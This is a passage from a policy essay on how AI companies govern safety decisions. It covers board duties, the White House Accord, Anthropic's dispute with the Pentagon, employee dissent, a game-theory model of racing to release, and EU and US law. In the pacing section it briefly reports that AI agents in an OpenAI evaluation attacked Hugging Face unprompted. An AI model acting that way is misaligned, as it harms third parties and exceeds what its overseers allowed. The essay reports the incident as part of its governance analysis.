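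Other results fit this case less well. Microsoft and Amazon, which have been governed as large listed companies for decades, scored only 25% and 21% on governance. Of the five companies the researchers placed at the frontier, the two with unusual structures scored highest. Founders who worry about safety might adopt both a special structure and a detailed framework, so this doesn't show that the structure produces the framework. But established corporate governance hadn't led Microsoft or Amazon to make strong written commitments about AI.

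The scores measure written policies rather than conduct, so a company that ignored a detailed policy would outscore one with careful staff and a brief policy. xAI, for example, promised in its framework to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without the usual report. G42's high marks also call for some caution, because the researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had helped write its framework. Anthropic replaced the policy the researchers scored in February 2026, and its board now has a committee for safety and risk.

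### The duty to monitor critical risks

Delaware law gives directors their own reason to want these controls. The leading modern case is *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which concerned Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream company. In 2015, listeria in Blue Bell's products killed three people. The company recalled everything it sold, shut its plants and laid off more than a third of its workers. It then ran so short of cash that it accepted an investment diluting its existing shareholders.

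One of those shareholders sued the directors. Drawing on company records, he alleged that the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report problems. Managers had received repeated warnings about contamination in the years before the outbreak, but the minutes contained no evidence that they had told the board.

A lower court dismissed the suit, but the Delaware Supreme Court revived it. The judges held that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for the board itself to monitor the company's central compliance risks. Food safety was "mission critical" for Blue Bell because the company sold only ice cream. Its managers had some safety procedures, and government inspectors visited the plants, but neither showed that the board was overseeing food safety.

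By the same reasoning, the directors of an AI company could be liable if they never put dangerous capabilities on their agenda. Such a failure counts as disloyalty, so directors can't rely on the charter provisions that usually protect them from paying damages for carelessness. In that respect, the ordinary duty is stricter than the balancing requirement for public benefit corporations.

Shareholders rarely win such claims, however. The judge in the 1996 *Caremark* case, which established the duty, called it possibly the hardest theory in corporate law to win on. Shareholders have to show that directors made no good-faith attempt to monitor the risk, or that they set up a system and then knowingly ignored its warnings. Even a clumsy system is usually enough to defeat the first claim. The *Marchand* ruling only allowed the case to continue, without finding anyone liable, and a later ruling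 did the same for a suit against Boeing's directors.

The duty might also apply less firmly to AI companies than to ice cream makers. Judges have mostly enforced it where a company broke the law, and have been reluctant to punish directors for misjudging a business risk. AI companies are subject to far fewer detailed safety laws than food companies are. That gap may be starting to narrow. Stelling and colleagues point out that California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own published framework, so a board that paid no attention to the framework could be neglecting a legal obligation.

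A board can satisfy the duty and still make a dangerous choice. If the directors of the imaginary company set up a risk committee, read the testers' report and voted to launch on Monday, they would have monitored the risk. As long as the launch was legal, the business judgment rule would generally protect their decision.

### The White House Accord

In September 2026, the US government asked AI companies to adopt much the same controls. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that created no new legal requirements. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026),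 described the approach as corporate "self-policing".

The accord fits on one page. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the four layers of oversight that each company agreed to set up:

- controls that monitor models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and that prevent them from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems;
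- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls;
- an independent board committee that receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

This is close to Schuett's model with an outside auditor added. The signatories include a company whose board is appointed by a nonprofit, one controlled by a trust and seven founders, and two that answer to a single founder. All of them made the same commitments under the accord, which fits the view that controls matter more than ownership.

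But the accord names no common auditor or standard method of testing, and it leaves the companies to work out standards together at regular meetings. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells AI assessments, so she has an interest in the answer, but the question is fair. If each company can choose its auditor and help write the standards, it can probably find an auditor who will approve what it already does. Board independence has a similar weakness at Meta and SpaceX, where the founder's votes decide who sits on the committee.

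Officials met the signatories on 3 December 2026 to set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the outside auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They said only that they "will aim to have" the board committee meet by the January date to review compliance.

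These dates count against the argument that shareholders' fear of a catastrophe is enough motivation. Experts had endorsed such controls in 2023, and any board could have adopted all of them then. Some companies had parts of the system, such as OpenAI's board committee, but all six agreed to the full set only after the White House asked them to.

### Losses larger than the company

In the earlier example with invented numbers, a release would earn a $1.5 trillion company $20 billion but carried a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, and shareholders still came out ahead on average. Better information wouldn't have changed their minds, since they already knew the odds.

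One reply is that most accidents would cost less than the company is worth. Suppose the release had a 5% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and the company had to pay for all of it. The shareholders would expect to lose $50 billion to earn $20 billion, so a board that served only them would delay the release. This reasoning holds only if the company pays for the harm. If criminals used the model to attack a hospital, a court might hold them responsible instead of the developer, and the shareholders would have much less to fear.

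Another reply is that investors who own a little of everything, as pension funds and index funds do, would also count losses at other companies. If half of the $10 trillion fell on other listed companies, these investors would together expect to lose 1% of $6.5 trillion, or $65 billion, and would want the company to wait.

Shareholders with diversified portfolios may not be able to make an AI company delay for safety. Founders hold the deciding votes at several AI companies, and most of a founder's wealth is usually in the company. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company also don't have to consider what shareholders own elsewhere. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Meta shareholder argued that the directors should have weighed the harm Meta's conduct did to the rest of its investors' portfolios. The judge dismissed the suit, holding that directors owe their duties to shareholders as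 investors in that company.

These replies cover many accidents, including most of the ones companies have experienced. They don't cover a catastrophe that costs far more than the company is worth, which is the kind of event Anthropic said it needed a trust for.

### Boards that know the risk and ship anyway

A board may also receive an accurate warning, believe it and still launch a model because a rival is four weeks from launching. All the controls would have worked without preventing the launch. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that warning, auditing and publishing reports don't amount to control. In their view, control requires identifiable people who can stop a decision in time to make a difference and who are accountable if they fail to. They note that independent evaluators of AI companies can generally warn but can't stop a decision.

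The frameworks that Stelling and colleagues read mostly leave the final decision with executives. OpenAI wrote that its leadership "is responsible for all final decisions, including accepting residual risks". Its internal safety advisers make recommendations, but leadership can decide without them. The board can reverse the decision afterwards, which is more than most of the other companies offered. The Anthropic policy that the researchers scored left the "ultimate determination" to the chief executive and the risk officer.

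Defenders of conventional governance reasonably answer that a warning makes it riskier for directors to go ahead. Directors who never saw the testers' report can plead ignorance after an accident. Once they have discussed it, the minutes record what they knew, and a shareholder may later obtain those minutes, as happened at Blue Bell. Directors who expect to explain themselves in court or to a newspaper will probably think harder about a launch.

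A conventional board can also partly bind itself. It could rule that no model goes on sale until the risk officer signs the assessment, and that only a vote of the full board, with written reasons, can override a refusal. The chief executive then could not launch a model alone. But the board could repeal the rule the next year, and shareholders who disliked the delays could elect directors who promised to repeal it. A trust makes it harder for shareholders to do this, but directors appointed by trustees might also hear the risk officer's warning and vote to launch.

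Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that a company could help outsiders judge any of these arrangements by publishing how many decisions its staff or auditors challenged, how many changed as a result, and whether anyone had ever used or tested the power to stop a release. They put most weight on the number of decisions that changed, since a good challenge can alter a plan before anyone needs to stop it.

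## The case that it comes down to the people in charge

Suppose the imaginary company now has every safeguard its critics could ask for: trustees with no money at stake, a board risk committee, and a rule that no model goes on sale until the risk officer signs the assessment. The testers still want three months, and the rival will still launch in four weeks. The chief executive tells the risk officer that the testers are being overcautious. Under the same rules, one officer would sign because the evidence is ambiguous and colleagues have worked on the launch for a year, while another would refuse and expect to lose the job by spring.

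The argument from character starts with how much the rules leave to the people in charge. Public benefit law lets directors balance profit against other interests largely as they see fit, OpenAI's terms allow a committee to halt a release without requiring it to, and most safety frameworks leave the final decision to executives. Trustees and shareholders mostly choose and remove the people who make the decisions. Whoever makes the safe choice may also lose money, friends or a job. Most of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman from OpenAI in 2023 lost their own seats within days. If this is right, a company with weak rules may be safer than one with excellent rules if its chief executive is braver.

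The idea is older than AI. Learned Hand, an American judge, said in a 1944 speech that once liberty dies in people's hearts, "no constitution, no law, no court can save it". Writers on AI companies seldom go that far. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the funder Open Philanthropy, comes fairly close. According to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he joined Anthropic in 2025 and argues that, for many people, working at such a company is the best way to steer advanced AI in a good direction. In giving that advice, he assumes that it matters a good deal who fills the jobs. But he has also taken structure seriously. He wrote on his blog, Cold Takes, that he had spoken with more than three organisations that found every traditional form of corporate governance unsatisfactory, because the stakes of their work were too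 great for shareholder control.

### What the Pentagon demanded

Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon is a good test of the argument, partly because the court case left a detailed record. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

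Anthropic's terms for military customers were looser than its terms for the public and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations, but they always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic couldn't directly see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

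In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. From December to March, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it preferred one.

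Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said he had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label the government had reserved for foreign adversaries, and cut it off from the department's contractors and from other agencies. Or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

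### What Amodei refused, and what it cost

Two days later, Amodei (2026) replied publicly in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the company could not "in good conscience" agree. He appealed to democratic values on surveillance, writing that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a full picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons on engineering grounds, because he thought current AI was too unreliable to power them, though they might one day prove critical to national defence. He also pointed out that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential.

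President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

The Pentagon agreement was worth at most about $25 million a quarter, while Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was almost $17 billion. Anthropic stood to lose much more if other customers left. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* describes contractors certifying that they didn't use Claude and rebuilding their tools around other models, while civilian agencies followed the Pentagon's lead and rivals moved in. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026) reported Anthropic's argument in March that the ban could cost it billions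 in revenue. By October it was saying that the blacklisting had cost it billions in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. That figure may be too high, since a company suing over its losses has a reason to estimate them generously.

Amodei heard the threats before he refused, so he could expect a heavy loss. His decision therefore mostly fits the definition of a costly safety choice. The limit on weapons fits better than the limit on surveillance, which protects civil liberties more than safety.

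Amodei kept both restrictions but was conciliatory about almost everything else. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) apologised for the tone of a leaked internal post, stressed how much Anthropic and the department had in common, and offered Claude at nominal cost while the military found a replacement. Techdirt's *Anthropic’s Statement To The ‘Department Of War’ Reads Like A Hostage Note* argued, perhaps rightly, that under any earlier administration people would have recognised this as "deeply alarming corporate groveling".

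### How the courts ruled

Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the government's measures in March and ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising its views, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misapplied a law about sabotage to a contract dispute. Officials conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model. Lin also noted that the department had kept negotiating with a company it presented as a saboteur. The day after the department completed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei to say "we are very close here".

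Her ruling didn't require anyone to buy Claude. The government kept its right to choose another AI vendor, as National Law Review's *Anthropic v. DoW* explained.

Anthropic then lost a case in Washington over a parallel designation under a different law. On 25 September a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to block work the department considered authorised. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the label depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The Pentagon could therefore keep Claude out of defence work, including work by contractors.

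Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

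### Could a conventional chief executive have done the same?

Under the business judgment rule, an ordinary chief executive with the board's support could legally have made Amodei's engineering argument almost word for word, since selling a product for a job it can't do reliably exposes a company to lawsuits. The argument about democratic values would have needed some link to the company's long-term interest, such as keeping customers' trust, but judges readily accept such links.

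Tim Cook did something similar at Apple, a company with one vote per share and no controlling shareholder. In February 2016 a federal magistrate ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock an iPhone that one of the San Bernardino attackers had used. Cook opposed the order in a public letter, and Apple fought it until the FBI found another way into the phone. The parallel is imperfect because privacy was already one of Apple's selling points, and nobody was threatening to ban defence contractors from dealing with the company.

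Anthropic's structure may have made refusal safer for Amodei. Trustees with no money at stake had chosen some of his directors, while a conventional board facing billions in losses might have told him to sign, or replaced him. But an unusual structure doesn't guarantee a refusal. A nonprofit appoints OpenAI's board, yet the company announced its own deal with the Pentagon at about the same time. The two decisions are hard to compare, though, because OpenAI later described its deal as confusing, according to Amodei.

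The record partly supports the view that the decision came down to the people in charge. Amodei conducted the negotiation, attended the meeting and put his name to the refusal, and the directors who could have overruled him evidently didn't. But he also helped design the company's structure. Founders who would turn down the Pentagon would probably also set up a trust, so one case can't separate the effect of the person from the effect of the trust.

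### Courage below the top

Chief executives rarely find a dangerous flaw themselves, so they depend on researchers to report it and sometimes to insist that it matters. An essay from the Brookings Institution argues that AI researchers have unusual influence because they are scarce and many companies want to hire them. It also suggests that they hear more criticism than their bosses and have less ego at stake in changing their minds.

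Jan Leike used that influence in May 2024. He had led OpenAI's work on controlling AI systems more capable than people, and Time reported that he and another safety leader left that month. In public posts he complained that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Anthropic hired him within weeks. A researcher whom rivals want can speak bluntly with less risk to their career, but Leike's departure also left OpenAI without the person who had been pressing it from inside.

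OpenAI's exit terms made such criticism expensive. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that month that departing employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had recently left, refused to sign although his shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. After the report appeared, Altman said that he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would. OpenAI then released most former employees from their promise not to criticise it.

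That kind of agreement works because of how AI companies pay people. They grant shares that "vest", or become the employee's own, only after a period of service. A tester at Anthropic might have had unvested shares worth $3 million at the price the public paid in its stock market listing. Those shares would have been worth about $4 million when trading opened, so quitting would have meant giving up about a third more money. Once shares have vested, though, wealth can make dissent easier, because someone with several million dollars doesn't need the next salary.

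Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, contrasted him with researchers, particularly from Google, who had resigned over safety after years of work and presumably with their shares secure. Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives", according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, and he called for more coordination between them. Giving up his Anthropic shares makes it hard to accuse him of trying to raise the company's value, but it's weaker evidence that Anthropic had done anything wrong. He told Mills that he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to beat competitors, and that he feared what pressure to race would do later.

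Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to judge a warning. An employee bound by confidentiality can tell the public that something is wrong but may not be able to show the test results, so the company can say the employee is mistaken. Whistleblower laws are of limited help. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2024 by thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, pointed out that these laws focus on illegal conduct. Many of the dangers that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. They asked companies to stop punishing criticism and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts.

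In 2026, California's SB-53 gave some AI company employees partial protection for reporting safety problems. AI developers may not retaliate against employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting a serious danger to the authorities or to a manager with the power to investigate it. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and tell directors at least quarterly what comes through it. A tester who uses that channel keeps their job, salary and unvested shares. But the law leaves out many staff who might notice a problem while doing other work, and no law can stop colleagues from avoiding someone who delayed their launch.

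### Leaders leave

A company that depends on a brave chief executive is safe only while that person stays, and founders retire, fall ill, quarrel and sell. Anthropic's founders cast their votes through a company with seven members, so Anthropic depends less on any one of them, but all seven will eventually leave.

Finding a successor with the same courage is difficult, because people show courage only when they have something to lose. A board can check whether a candidate has run a large business, but not easily whether they would turn down billions, since few people have ever had the chance. Candidates who admire the founders will say they would have refused the Pentagon too, and many will believe it. A board could look for smaller refusals earlier in a career, such as a cancelled product or a resignation on principle, but those episodes often make an executive look difficult to work with.

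The people most willing to object tend to leave first. When someone like Leike or Coxon resigns, the public may learn something, but the remaining employees are, on average, a little less likely to object.

### Sincere leaders talk themselves into things

An executive who cares deeply about safety can still find a good reason to launch, and at an AI company that reason is often competition from a rival. Karnofsky told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that if Anthropic announced it was slowing down, some competitors would be delighted, because they would have a better chance of winning and could recruit more easily. He may well be right, but an executive could use the same point to justify almost any release. Coxon complained that what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped people at Anthropic justify pushing ahead.

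Money makes the reasoning harder to check. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, and 80,000 Hours noted that her stake makes it impossible for others to see him as independent wherever he works. Anthropic's founders each have billions of dollars that depend on the company's success. This doesn't show that they are wrong about the race, but changing their minds would be very expensive, and people in that position don't usually notice how much the money affects them.

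Agreeing with a warning doesn't oblige anyone to act on it. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems behave as intended, responded to Coxon's resignation by saying that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger, like everyone else who stays, might reasonably think he can do more good inside the company.

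### Meta and the founder nobody can remove

The extra votes that would protect a brave founder from angry shareholders also protect Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, whose record is less reassuring.

In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook (now Meta) $5 billion for breaking a 2012 agreement to protect users' data. Shareholders couldn't outvote Zuckerberg, so they sued him and ten other current and former directors and officers for letting the violations happen, and asked them to repay the company $8 billion of their own money. The defendants denied the claims, then settled on undisclosed terms in July 2025, just before the second day of trial, according to Al Bayan's *تسوية بـ8 مليارات دولار في قضايا انتهاك خصوصية ضد زوكربيرغ وميتا*.

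A larger case followed in 2026, when American states accused Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to addict children, misleading the public about their safety and collecting young children's data. On 26 August Meta agreed to pay up to $16.68 billion to settle with 29 states, according to the Reuters report in CNA's *Meta reaches US$16.68 billion settlement over social media harms to children*. Meta denied wrongdoing, and the settlement ended the trial before a verdict. By then Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, had admitted promoting new safety tools for teenagers without disclosing that few had adopted them in early tests, and other witnesses had testified that Meta knew the tools didn't work. Khaleej Times' *Meta agrees to pay $16.7 billion settlement to US states* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg had also been expected to testify.

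Meta's shares rose 2.3% in early trading on news of the settlement. The states had suggested penalties of about $200 billion, so investors had some reason for relief. The states also obtained changes that shareholder activists lacked the votes to force, such as default time limits for teenagers and an independent auditor who may speak directly to the attorneys general, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026).

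It's harder to say that founder control caused the harm. Snap, Alphabet and ByteDance, the owners of Snapchat, YouTube and TikTok, face thousands of similar lawsuits. None of them offers a conventionally governed rival to compare with Meta, because Snap and Alphabet also give their founders extra votes and ByteDance is a private company. A board that investors could replace might have pursued teenage users just as eagerly. The Meta case does show that when an entrenched founder makes choices outsiders consider dangerous, the remedy may have to come from courts and governments, years after the harm began.

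### Choosing brave people and asking less of them

Defenders of structure can accept most of the argument from character and still think that structure matters, because someone has to choose the people in charge. Trustees filling a board seat can look for candidates who have given up money or a job over a principle and who don't need the director's fee. They can also decline to appoint the chief executive's friends. But this takes some courage, particularly when the chief executive has a favourite, so the outcome still depends on character, in this case the trustees'. The problem may be easier at their level, since they choose directors only a few times a decade, and usually not when a rival is about to launch a product.

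Companies can also make it easier for safety staff to resign over a documented concern. They could let those staff keep the shares due to vest that year, pay for independent legal advice, and release them from any promise not to criticise the company. Some people would abuse the offer by finding a concern shortly before a departure they had already planned. At a company with Anthropic's revenue, a few undeserved payments would do far less harm than one ignored warning.

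How a company arranges the decision to launch also affects how much courage it takes to delay one. If a launch goes ahead unless someone objects, the risk officer has to object in front of people who have worked on the model for a year. If the launch can't happen until the officer signs, an officer with doubts can hold off on signing, and the chief executive has to make the case for launching.

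## The case that no company can do it alone

Suppose the risk officer at the imaginary company refuses to sign, the board backs the refusal, and the testers get their three months. The rival still launches in four weeks. Customers who wanted the new capabilities buy them from the rival, and if its model has the same flaw, anyone who wants help breaking into a network can get it from that model. The company has given up $2 billion, and the public may be hardly any safer.

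Trustees, risk committees and brave executives govern only their own company, and a company that waits loses ground to its competitors. On this view, companies will reliably choose safety only when a law, or an agreement that is hard to leave, also binds their competitors.

### Two companies with the same flaw

For example, companies A and B might each have a finished model with a known flaw. Each must decide whether to release it or wait, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers are invented and measure how well each company does, in no particular unit.

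| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 2, B gets 10 |
| A releases | A gets 10, B gets 2 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |

If B waits, A gets 10 by releasing and 8 by waiting. If B releases, A gets 5 by releasing and 2 by waiting. Releasing is better for A whatever B does, so game theorists call it a dominant strategy. The same is true for B, so both release and get 5, although each would get 8 if both waited.

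Now suppose A has a trust whose directors count the harm A's own release would do to the public, which they put at 4. Releasing is then worth 6 to A if B waits and 1 if B releases, so A waits in either case. B has no trust, so it releases and gets 10. A gets 2 and is now the weaker company, even though the trust worked as its designers hoped.

How much the public benefits from A's restraint depends on the kind of harm. If each model gives bad medical advice to its own users, that restraint prevents roughly half the damage, but it prevents almost none if criminals need only one flawed model.

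A fine of 4 for releasing would change A's choice just as the trust did, but it would also apply to B, so both would wait and get 8. Any fine above 3 would have this effect. With a fine between 2 and 3, waiting is better only if the other company waits too. At 2.5, A should wait only if it thinks B is more likely than not to wait. So even a fairly weak rule can work if each company can check what the other is doing.

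The example leaves out, among other things, that AI companies release models every few months, so they could reward a rival for waiting or punish it for rushing at the next release. Customers might also prefer the company that waited, but their preference would have to be worth more than 3 to A to make waiting the better choice when B releases.

### What Anthropic and its rivals say

Dario Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the whole industry must improve its models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He had changed his mind because AI systems had begun helping to build their successors, and because AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to.

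The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

- AI companies give outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's, so that they can check whether a company follows its own safety practices.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance.
- The United States and other democracies seek agreement with authoritarian governments, including China's.

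A company can take only the first step alone, and Anthropic committed to it. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same access within hours, and that Elon Musk said Amodei was right.

The second step has a legal problem, as Amodei acknowledged. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back products, because that is how cartels raise prices. An older proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, shows what such an agreement might involve. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain work and the other developers pause related work, until they have suitable safeguards. That would keep the first company to find a problem from falling behind, but without government approval, the developers might all face antitrust suits.

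In an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, staff at the leading AI companies say that companies and countries face "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow." They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet. The letter had 1,224 signatures when thezvi reproduced it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

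When Anthropic prepared to list its shares, its prospectus also warned investors that its models might improve more slowly than those of competitors that don't limit themselves in the same way, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. On thezvi's reading, the company will host evaluators by itself but will do the rest only if the whole industry does. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, Anthropic had already dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, and in June it said it would pause only if its leading competitors verifiably did too.

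Restraint doesn't even fully protect a company's reputation. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, the prospectus also warned that a serious incident with any company's model could expose Anthropic to a public backlash and sweeping regulation.

Anthropic has nevertheless accepted at least one delay that its competitors didn't share. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), it postponed the first stage of training a new model by more than a month to guard against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that would let a thief run a copy. A theft would also have hurt Anthropic commercially, so this delay was easier to justify than one that mainly protected people outside the company.

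Amodei also thinks competition can make companies more responsible. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company's responsible practices attract recruits and customers, and its rivals copy those practices. When someone joins Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says this "almost without fail" makes those companies more interested in the practice. But his evidence is his own experience of hiring, and copying a popular practice usually costs a rival much less than a three-month delay.

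Amodei also conceded that a company has more of this influence when it leads, and that leading speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thought the influence did not justify the speedup, because rivals who copy Anthropic's safety practices are also racing it to build more powerful AI.

### Bills that arrive during a delay

Anthropic has committed to heavy spending on computing whether or not it has a new model to sell. Its purchases and leases, as reported in November 2026, total about $895 billion, or roughly 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Some of that spending is avoidable. According to Yeni Şafak, Anthropic has committed since late 2025 to pay at least $417 billion regardless of business conditions, and contracts that it could cancel or had only planned would nearly double that amount.

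SpaceXAI, the AI business of Musk's SpaceX, is both a supplier to Anthropic and a competitor. Anthropic agreed to pay it about $3.1 billion a month once all the promised capacity was available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That contract alone would cost about $9.3 billion over a three-month delay.

Costs that a company owes whether it releases or waits don't change which choice earns more. If A and B each owe 3, every number in the example falls by 3, so the gap between releasing and waiting stays the same. But a company that waits while its rival releases now loses 1 instead of earning 2. Directors who might accept a smaller profit may refuse to risk running out of money.

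Anthropic was not close to running out of money. According to thezvi, it had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June. He quotes the Wall Street Journal, which put Anthropic's cloud contracts at around $450 billion over seven to ten years, or $45 billion to $64 billion a year. The company's reserves could cover those contracts for two or three years even if it had no revenue.

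Revenue could suffer sooner. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter, Yeni Şafak reported, so a company that held back one new model would soon be selling mostly old ones. Open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by only about four months, according to the same report, so a three-month delay would use up most of that lead.

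### Evaluators inside the building

In October 2026 Anthropic began to keep its promise about outside evaluators. Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge in public without revealing the redacted material.

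Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access later.

OpenAI's record on its matching pledge is less clear. Reuters reported in the same week that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. Both also choose their own evaluators. The White House Accord, which they signed in September, calls for an outside auditor but doesn't change that.

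Evaluators could still help with the problem in the example, though they can't make either company wait. A company that would wait if it trusted its rival to wait needs to know what the rival is doing, and evaluators inside both companies could tell it. Amodei himself argues that voluntary standards will work better if embedded evaluators can verify that companies follow them.

### What the law can compel

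The European Union has the strongest powers. Its AI Act places the heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Providers must evaluate these models, test them adversarially and report serious incidents (Mehta, 2026, *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*).

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through appointed experts, and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that disobeys risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate, 3% of annual turnover would be about $2 billion, the same as the imaginary company would lose by waiting.

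But the Act doesn't require a company to get permission before it releases a model. The imaginary company could release its model, and the Commission would have to investigate while customers were using it.

American state laws require disclosure more than restraint. California's SB-53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, compared with the $2 billion that the delay would cost the imaginary company.

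New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version legislators passed in 2025 would have barred companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated a law much closer to California's. Illinois legislators have also taken up a frontier AI bill, SB 315.

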